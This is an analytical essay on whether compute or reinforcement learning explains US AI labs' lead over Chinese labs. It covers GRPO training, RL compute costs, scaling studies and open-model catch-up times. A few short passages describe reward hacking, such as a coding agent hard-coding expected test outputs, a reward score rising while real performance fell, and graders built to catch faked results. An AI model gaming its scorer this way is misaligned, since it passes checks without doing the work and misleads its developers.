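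A similar problem with DeepSeek-V3 matters more for the comparison with China. The study lists the model's training compute as about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what the 6ND rule gives if you count all its parameters instead of just the active ones. The right figure is 18 times lower, so the study seems to make DeepSeek look much less efficient than it was.

This also affects one of the study's own checks, which left out the models with outside estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model of the last period, at 73%, and compute still made the largest contribution to the gain since Llama 2, at 1.5 in log-odds. If only active parameters are counted, compute contributes about 0.5 of the total gain of 1.8 that the scores imply, so most of the gain came from something else. The 0.5 is rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data would also change b.

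Even an accurate developer term wouldn't show why one company is more efficient than another. Mertens and colleagues suggest fine-tuning, high-quality data, teacher models and engineering as possible reasons, so the term combines several of the rival explanations for the US lead. Microsoft's small Phi models, for example, learned largely from text written by OpenAI's models. The 6ND rule leaves out the compute used to train those teacher models, so Microsoft looks extremely efficient.

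### What the regression leaves out

The researchers excluded reasoning models because the data don't include the compute a model uses while it works through a problem. More of that compute can raise scores considerably. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The 6ND rule also leaves out the compute that labs use for reinforcement learning. When the researchers added back ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

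GPT-5 came out five months after the data end and would have fit the equation badly. It was a better model than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI finds that it took less compute to train, partly because market pressure left OpenAI little time to scale up its new post-training methods on a larger model. OpenAI was still using more compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and projects $9 billion for 2025. Compute for experiments can produce much of a lab's progress even when its final training run shrinks, and this regression would count that progress as "secret sauce".

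MMLU-Pro is also an old kind of test. It consists of exam questions and doesn't test tool use or long tasks, where much of the competition now is. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it as a legacy evaluation. GPT-4.5 had the highest MMLU-Pro score in the study, but Epoch AI analyst Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

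Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals. That seems right over several years, given how much compute frontier models have used. But a lab with a tenth of its competitors' compute could still stay only a few months behind them, and sometimes pass one.

### Rich labs that fell behind Moonshot

Moonshot passed several richer competitors in July 2026, when Interconnects ranked its Kimi K3 third among the labs' best models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI's Grok 4.5 was fourth, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 fifth, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 sixth and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash seventh.

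Compute arguably explains Zhipu's position less well than Moonshot's, since Zhipu spends only a small fraction of what the leading US labs spend on it. Interconnects points out that Google and Meta have some of the largest cash flows of any business in history. Well-funded American startups haven't done better either. Thinking Machines had just released its first model, Inkling, which Interconnects considered strong but not at K3's level.

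xAI is the clearest case, because its whole strategy has been to build very large clusters of chips quickly. Its Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. K3's pretraining probably took 1 to 2 × 10²⁵, so xAI had used at least five times as much 17 months earlier. The company's Colossus 2 data center is larger still. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected it to be capable of more than 40 such runs a month by the end of 2026. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by outside estimates, so Colossus 2 could in principle repeat K3's pretraining at least once a day.

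The July ranking is limited evidence for a few reasons. It compares Moonshot's largest model with one from Flash, Google's line of faster and cheaper models. Meta had started the Muse Spark line only that spring. Google also needs chips for its search engine and cloud customers.

The comparison is also between the most successful Chinese lab and the US labs that were doing worst. With the bell curve from earlier, a single lab beats a rival with ten times the compute 13% of the time. If five equally good Chinese labs each release a model, the best of the five beats the model of a given lab with ten times the compute about 36% of the time, and beats the models of three such labs at once roughly 10% of the time. These figures assume that every lab is equally efficient on average and that the 41-fold spread applies to flagships. But they suggest that K3's ranking would be only moderately unlikely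 if compute matters a lot, so the ranking doesn't rule that out.

### What the rich labs released next

The richer labs' later models are a better test. If compute is decisive, those labs should have passed Moonshot and stayed ahead.

xAI, which now goes by SpaceXAI, passed K3 in 27 days. Grok 4.6 came out on August 12 and scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, five points more than Grok 4.5 and just ahead of K3, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 63, and Fable 5, at 62, scored higher. Grok 4.6 cost as much per task as K3, so it didn't win simply by running up a larger bill.

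Grok 4.6 differed from Grok 4.5 in more than training compute. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the new model had a longer supplemental training run, a better optimizer, more engineering data and curated text written by other models. The company then used Grok 4.5 to rewrite its fine-tuning examples and filtered out the bad ones before starting reinforcement learning. It doesn't say how much each step helped.

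Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the Intelligence Index on September 2, ranking third overall (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). It was Meta's fourth Muse Spark model in five months, and only Meta's partners could use it at the time.

These leads were only a few points, and they were on an older version of the index. On October 27 Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests, so 60% of the index now depends on private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had announced four days earlier, was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 behind on the new one. A narrow lead over K3 on the old version is therefore weak evidence that xAI or Meta had the better model.

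On the new version, Artificial Analysis gave the top five places to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, led by Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next at 50, ahead of K3.1 Pro at 46. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, now one of the three leading US models. Of the three companies that trailed K3 in July, Google has most clearly benefited from its resources.

Meta did less well. Its Muse Wonder scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), two points below Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. Another version, Muse Wonder Full, had the best score of any model on one of the index's nine tests. Meta is probably about level with Moonshot, despite having much more money.

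xAI's position is harder to judge. It released Grok 4.7 on September 21, as Deutscher reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026). Its next model, Grok 4.8, still had no official release date or benchmark results in early December, according to Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*. Musk has said that it has 2.5 trillion parameters, slightly fewer than K3, and that it is "not as good" as Opus 5.5. Since Opus 5.5 is 12 points ahead of K3.1 Pro, Grok 4.8 could fall well short of it and still beat Moonshot's best.

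A shortage of chips doesn't seem to have delayed Grok 4.8. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that xAI rewrote its software for reinforcement learning and for running models in C and C++. Musk gave the rewrite as one reason for the delay. The team also revised its fine-tuning data. A large data center can't make up for months spent on such work, though it may let a lab move faster once the work is done.

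All five of these US companies almost certainly have much more compute than Moonshot, and no lab with as little compute as Moonshot has led the field. But compute doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of Meta and xAI, which can afford as many chips as they can use. Whatever explains that gap could also explain part of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead over the Chinese labs.

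## How does reinforcement learning add capability, and what does it cost?

Reinforcement learning (RL) may explain part of the performance gap that training compute doesn't. According to SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so for about 18 months its flagship models improved through post-training alone. RL mainly makes a model reliable at things its base version could do only occasionally. At first, RL took little compute. DeepSeek's first reasoning model used less than 4% as much chip time for RL as for pretraining. Since then, at least one US company has spent more on post-training than was spent on pretraining its base model.

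### One training step

DeepSeek introduced a widely used RL method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ. A program checks each answer and gives it a score r, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer i:

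Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Finally, it adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in the others less probable.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all eight were right or all eight were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

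The algorithm also limits how far the model can move at once. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For each token, training tries to increase

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, for example, training gains nothing by making a token from a good answer more than 1.2 times as probable in one round. GRPO also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts too far from a reference copy of itself.

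The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares each answer's score with the score predicted by a second model, which is usually about as large as the one in training. GRPO saves a lot of memory by using the group's average score instead, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that labs often run GRPO with many more answers per question. DeepSeek used 64 in its first experiment, in which a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

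### Why long tasks are harder

The same procedure works for agents, whose attempts include tool calls and their results. The score might depend on whether a program passes its tests at the end. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), for example, describes small models that learned to plan trips from groups of eight attempts, each with up to 60 tool calls.

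Sparse rewards are one difficulty. In the simplest version of GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent takes 200 steps and a single mistake ruins the result, training also discourages the 199 good steps. These wrong penalties average out over many attempts, but needing so many attempts makes learning slow. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the coding company Cursor as saying that "credit assignment during RL is becoming an increasingly difficult challenge" as attempts grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

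The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that RL on tasks that take more than a million tokens per attempt yields about a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the model gets less than one bit per million tokens.

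Labs can score parts of an attempt instead of just the result. DeepSeek got better results in mathematics when it scored each step of the reasoning. For the trip planners, another model converted each finished plan into a structured form so a program could check the requirements separately. But someone has to work out what counts as a good step or a partial success, and for open-ended work that is often unclear.

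Long attempts also slow training, because a coding agent has to run software and wait for the results, and a batch isn't complete until its slowest attempt ends. Simon Willison quotes Cursor as saying it needs to run hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments at once. Labs can reduce the time chips sit idle by having some generate attempts while others update the model, but the attempts then come partly from a slightly outdated model.

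Finally, a model may learn to game the scorer. For example, a coding agent could pass a test by hard-coding the expected output. DeepSeek had this problem when it trained R1 with a second model that scored answers for helpfulness. The helpfulness score kept rising while R1's performance at competitive programming fell. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. Tasks whose scorers are hard to game are therefore valuable, and whether US labs have more of them is partly a question about data.

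### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented early example of large-scale RL is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. At each of the 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding and logic. Simple programs checked whether the answers were correct and in the right format.

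R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. When it answered each question 16 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. The model's responses also became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, though DeepSeek had rewarded only the final answer and the format. Accuracy jumped after training step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens.

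R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples and alternated between fine-tuning and RL. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper published in Nature, gives the scores after each stage. The first fine-tuning lowered the AIME score to 59%, and RL then raised it to 74%. R1 ended at 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero, but it scored 87.6 to R1-Zero's 24.7 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. R1-Zero still did better on graduate-level science questions, scoring 75.8% to R1's 71.5%.

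R1-Zero learned from surprisingly little information. It generated about 5.3 million answers (10,400 steps of 512 answers each), and each was marked right or wrong, so the marks contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. A model could hardly learn mathematics from scratch with so few bits, so R1-Zero must have relied heavily on what it had already learned. These bits still had a large effect, which shows that the number of bits is a poor measure of how useful training is.

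### Counting the compute

The 6ND rule covers the training part of RL, but the model also has to generate the text first, which takes about 2N operations per token. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) therefore estimates RL compute as

C = 2N × (tokens generated) + 6N × (tokens trained on)

If a lab trains once on everything the model generates, the total compute is 8N per token, according to *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026). *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts a pass through the reference copy, which brings the total to 10N.

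Kimi K2 has 32.6 billion active parameters, so an RL run of a trillion tokens would take

C = 8 × (32.6 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP

RL on a trillion tokens would use about 9% of K2's pretraining compute and cover ten million agent attempts of 100,000 tokens each. To match pretraining compute, Moonshot would have to run RL on about 11.6 trillion tokens.

These figures leave out the compute needed to score answers. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that this is negligible when a simple rule checks the answer but can be substantial when another model does. The formula also leaves out the ordinary computers that run the software when a model uses tools.

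Counting operations also understates how long RL occupies the chips. R1-Zero's RL took 101,000 chip hours on Nvidia H800s, which would have cost about $202,000 to rent. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 chip hours for each trillion tokens of pretraining, or about 2.7 million in all, so the RL took 3.8% as much chip time as pretraining. Assuming R1-Zero's answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the 8N rule gives only about 0.5% as many operations as pretraining. Much of the difference probably comes from generation, which is slow because the model produces tokens one after another.

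### How much developers spend

DeepSeek's figures show that its post-training grew quickly. Post-training for V3 took only 5,000 chip hours in December 2024, about 0.2% of the total. A year later, the company spent more than 10% of the cost of pretraining on post-training for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured the whole process of building a family of language models and found that RL took about 1.4 million chip hours, or 17% of the total. Generating attempts used most of the RL time and energy.

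Cursor went much further, though it did not pretrain its own base models. For Composer 1.5, it scaled up RL twentyfold from the previous version and used more compute for post-training than had gone into pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, reports that about 85% of the model's total compute went into "additional Composer training and RL". Cursor's figure doesn't separate RL from the other training.

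The leading US labs publish less. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. We don't have comparable figures for the US flagship models of late 2026.

Repeated increases of this size soon add a lot to total training compute. If RL takes 4% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only about a third to the total, but the next tenfold increase brings RL to four times the compute of pretraining. Because RL still used little compute in early 2025, a lab with few chips could copy the new method at nearly full scale. As RL's share of training compute grows, a tenfold disadvantage in compute matters more.

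A large RL budget doesn't guarantee a leading model either, as Grok 4 showed.

### What more RL compute buys

Khatri and colleagues studied the returns to RL compute in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on similar problems that they had held back. Its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

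R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the success rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling the rate approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In Khatri and colleagues' best recipe, B was about 2. The model then gets half the possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. To test the curve, they fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of a training run and extended the run to 100,000. The curve closely predicted the second half.

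Some choices raised the ceiling, and others mainly got the model there faster:

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More questions per training step | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Different formula for updating the model | Higher ceiling |
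| Generating and training at the same time | Faster |
| Order and selection of problems | Mostly faster |
| How the algorithm rescales scores | Little difference |

The two groups are not clearly separate. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they got there. Their final update formula came from MiniMax, a Chinese lab.

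The curve holds for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. A lab that has nearly reached the ceiling gains little from more chips unless it also uses a larger model, longer attempts or new problems. Some recipes that looked best in short runs did worse in long ones, which favors labs with enough compute for long tests. But because the good recipes scaled predictably, a lab with less compute can learn a lot from the first part of a run.

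It's unclear how far these results apply to frontier models. The largest model in the study was Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 17 billion active parameters, and none of the runs involved long agent tasks. In later experiments, Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that similar curves predicted progress well for some mixtures of training problems and some tests but not others (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026).

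Toby Ord is more pessimistic about the returns. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* summarizes his argument that RL mainly teaches models to use longer outputs well, so users pay for the gains every time they run the model. He estimates that RL compute must increase about 10,000-fold to give the same benefit as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and that there is too little data on RL scaling to be confident. R1-Zero and the experiments by Khatri and colleagues both support the link between RL and longer outputs, but neither shows whether the 10,000-fold figure is right.

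### Does RL create new abilities?

If RL only draws out what a model learned in pretraining, a lab's success with RL depends heavily on its base model. But if RL can create new abilities, a lab could use it to overtake a rival with a better base model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

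pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its average chance of solving a problem in one try rises from 3% to 30%. With 256 tries per problem, though, the base model's average chance is 96%, while the RL-trained model's is 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better than their base models on a single try in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, but the base models caught up and then passed them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 tries. The base models also assigned high probability to the solutions that their RL-trained versions wrote, so they could already produce those solutions.

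Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard problems from one benchmark. For 24 of them, at least one solution had sound reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. DeepSeek similarly found in 2024 that RL made its mathematics model's most common answer right more often but didn't increase the share of problems it could solve at all. Yue and colleagues did find that training on a stronger model's solutions let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

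Other research suggests that RL can add capability. ProRL, a long RL run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reportedly found solution strategies that the base model lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes RL's limits to the standard training method, which can't learn from problems the model never solves, though those are the most likely to require new abilities. The paper argues that choosing and ordering problems better can overcome this.

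Cheng and colleagues found that RL can either increase or reduce the share of problems a model can solve when given many tries. They trained models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families on mathematics and gave them up to 1,024 tries per problem. Most often, RL raised the success rate on a single try but reduced that share, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen model rarely solved before training, RL raised the model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 tries.

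They also compared the strategies the Qwen model used before and after RL, using 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.2 to 2.7. But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the base model's 16 answers. In one coding problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the model trained with RL used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16 answers.

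This is weaker evidence of new abilities than it looks, because a strategy the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that RL can increase the number of problems a model solves in a limited number of tries just by making rare strategies more common.

For short problems, RL mostly seems to draw out abilities that the base model already has. This limit matters less on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake about 0.5% of the time. If RL raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will succeed about 61% of the time. On a 200-step task, its success rate rises from less than one in a billion to 13%. The agent may have learned nothing new about any single step, but it can now do tasks that the base model would almost never finish. The example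 ignores the agent's ability to notice and fix mistakes, which RL can also improve. Yue and colleagues didn't test tasks with many rounds of action and feedback, and they suggest that RL on such tasks might produce new abilities.

A lab with a better base model should still get more out of the same RL. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, Llama 4 Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute. Guo and colleagues attribute R1's success to the "substantial potential" of the pretrained model, along with hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute.

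RL gains also don't transfer reliably to other kinds of tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems. On many tests outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. A lab that wants a broadly capable model therefore probably needs to train it on many kinds of tasks.

OpenAI's 18 months with GPT-4o also suggest that a good base model leaves a lot of room for improvement. Two labs with equally good base models could end up with very different capabilities if one does RL much better. Cursor has tried to exploit this by building Composer on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese base model that anyone can download. But when it released Composer 2.5, Cursor was already working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute, so it apparently didn't expect more RL on Kimi K2.5 to be enough.

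## Is the US lead a lead in reinforcement learning?

The US lead is probably only partly a lead in reinforcement learning (RL). US labs could be ahead in RL because they have better algorithms, run RL on a larger scale, or are better at the engineering that long agent tasks require. Chinese labs publish algorithms that American companies use, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have built very large systems for training agents. A US lead in scale is more likely, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the figures that would confirm it. US labs were also first with reasoning models and reliable agents, and Chinese labs took about four to nine months to match the first of each on benchmarks.

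### Algorithms

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually detailed view of RL at an American company. Cursor started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and trained it with a variant of GRPO, the DeepSeek method that compares each attempt with others at the same task. Among other changes, Cursor stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose eight attempts all solve a task, but one scores 0.99 instead of 1 because of a small style penalty. Standard GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had failed and the other seven had succeeded. Without the division, its advantage is about −0.009, compared with −0.875 if it had failed.

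DeepSeek had already dropped the same division in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. Both companies also record which experts handle each token when the model writes an attempt, then use the same experts for that token in training. Otherwise, small differences between the generation and training software can send a token to different experts, and training then adjusts the wrong parameters. DeepSeek considers this fix crucial for stable RL. In their large RL study, Khatri and colleagues likewise settled on an update formula from MiniMax.

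Chinese labs have kept changing their methods since then. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then merged more than ten of them into one model. The merged model writes its own attempts, and training minimizes

loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from those of specialist i, and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, while ordinary RL may give it one score for an attempt of 100,000 tokens. Moonshot did much the same for Kimi K3 with nine specialists. All the teachers were the labs' own models, so this is different from training on the outputs of American ones.

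OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less, so they could still have better methods. OpenAI certainly had a valuable secret in September 2024, when only it knew how to train o1, but DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Epoch AI points to a published experiment in which a better recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same increase in RL compute. An unpublished improvement of that size could matter a lot. But Epoch AI thinks much of the progress in RL since o1 has come from better and more varied tasks, which would make a US lead in RL an advantage in data.

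### The size of RL runs

In December 2025, DeepSeek listed too little compute for post-training as one of three main weaknesses of open models, and wrote that the gap to closed models seemed to be widening. Seven months later, Moonshot disagreed, writing that open labs had moved fast on RL but neglected the size of their base models. Each claim could have been right when it was written, since Chinese labs were quickly increasing their RL.

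The public figures are few, and some are estimates that SemiAnalysis made in January 2026. They show compute used after pretraining as a share of pretraining compute:

| Model | Country | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | China | 4%, RL only, by chip time | Disclosed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | US | Under 5% | Estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | China | Over 10% | Disclosed |
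| Qwen models (January 2026) | China | About 5% | Estimate |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | US, on a Chinese base | About 570% | Disclosed |
| Latest Claude and GPT models | US | Unknown | Not published |

These shares don't show that US labs generally put more of their compute into RL. Google had one of the best models of 2025 while devoting no larger a share of compute to post-training than Alibaba did. The absolute amounts could still differ greatly, because 5% of a pretraining run ten times as large is ten times as much compute.

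Cursor's figure is the most useful, because it can be converted into an approximate budget. Apart from the 85% that Cursor added, the model's compute came equally from Moonshot's K2 and K2.5, at 7.5% each, according to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*. The equal shares are plausible, because Moonshot trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion further tokens, according to AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, nearly as many as it had used for K2. If 7.5% corresponds to the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of K2's pretraining, then

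Cursor's share = (0.85 / 0.075) × (3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP. Cursor, a much smaller developer than OpenAI or Anthropic, seems to have used over three times as much compute to improve one coding model, though that includes some further pretraining on code as well as RL.

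A similar estimate for K3 is much rougher. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot created 51 million sandboxes (the isolated computers in which agents work) for training and evaluation. If each hosted one attempt of 100,000 tokens, the 8N rule gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of Cursor's budget. But the attempts could easily have been several times shorter or longer, some sandboxes were copies made for grading, and the estimate excludes RL done without sandboxes.

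*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index. It cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. This is the closest thing we have to an experiment on the RL explanation. An American company kept the Chinese base model, K2.5, added more than five times its compute in further training, and got a coding agent that could compete with the leading US models. K2.5's later training therefore probably limited its coding ability more than its pretraining did.

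The result covers only coding, though, and Cursor's tests also show that the base model matters. Cursor made three versions of a small Qwen model with different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then gave each the same RL. The versions that predicted code better before RL earned higher rewards after it. A US model's apparent advantage in RL could therefore come partly from a better base model.

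### Engineering for long tasks

RL on long agent tasks requires a lot of engineering that has little to do with the learning algorithm. For example, DeepSeek had to handle interruptions for V4, because its chips sometimes fail or switch to more urgent work while the model is partway through an attempt. If the system restarted those attempts from the beginning, short ones would be more likely to finish. If the chance of interruption were 1% for every 1,000 tokens, a 10,000-token attempt would finish 90% of the time and a 200,000-token attempt 13%. The training data would then contain too many short attempts, and the model would learn to write less. DeepSeek instead saves every token as the model writes it and resumes from the last saved token.

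DeepSeek's system handles hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, about as many as Cursor says it needs. Moonshot's sandboxes can sit idle 98% of the time while the model writes its next step, so Moonshot built a way to pause one in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49. Moonshot also trained K3 with many configurations of the software around the model, including ones modeled on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so that K3 would not depend on one set of tools. Moonshot's graders check for common ways to cheat and, for example, give a zero to a web project that fakes the required result.

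Moonshot reports that K3 scored 88.3% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42% on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, against 35% for Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek reports that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a fairly small model released in September, substantially narrowed the gap with closed models on agent tasks. These are the companies' own results, but they don't suggest that Chinese labs lack the engineering to train good agents.

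### How quickly open models catch up

The best attempt to measure catch-up over several years is SemiAnalysis' August 2026 study by Evan Cloutier, Max Kan, Jordan Nanos and Dylan Patel. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and compares open and closed models on tests from each era. SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself, using software and hardware from the time of release for the open models and fixed versions of the closed ones.

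For the early scaling era, SemiAnalysis used GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programs), TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro (exam questions). Its tests for the reasoning era included the AIME mathematics contest and Humanity's Last Exam. For the agent era, it used Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus (web research), τ³-banking (tool use in a banking setting) and DeepSWE (software engineering). On each test, it set the era's best result to 100 and scaled the other models' results to match, then averaged the tests with equal weights.

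At the start of the early-scaling era, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, far ahead of the 39.9 scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B, the first open model to come anywhere near the frontier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B closed that gap in July 2024 with a score of 86. DeepSeek-V3 then scored 94.1 in December 2024, almost level with GPT-4o at 95.5. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter, so the level that open models had to reach hardly rose.

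The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The initial gap was only 12.1 points this time, because DeepSeek released R1 soon afterwards. DeepSeek closed the gap in May 2025 with an updated version, R1-0528, which scored 78. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 scored 56.3, passing Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 scored 72.4, passing GPT-5.2.

| Era | Early closed leader | Open model that caught up | Months |
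|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 |
| Reasoning | o1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo. SemiAnalysis concludes that catch-up time has halved with each era, a trend it calls "remarkably consistent".

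That's a strong conclusion to draw from three eras, and it depends on which models you compare. If GPT-5.2 marks the start of the agent era, catch-up time fell by less than a third, from 8.5 months to 6. In the LessWrong analysis of benchmark thresholds, the original R1 crossed several of o1-preview's thresholds after only 4.3 months, which would mean that catch-up didn't get faster between the reasoning and agent eras. Also, the open model that caught up in the first era was American, so the fall from 17 months to 8.5 doesn't measure Chinese progress.

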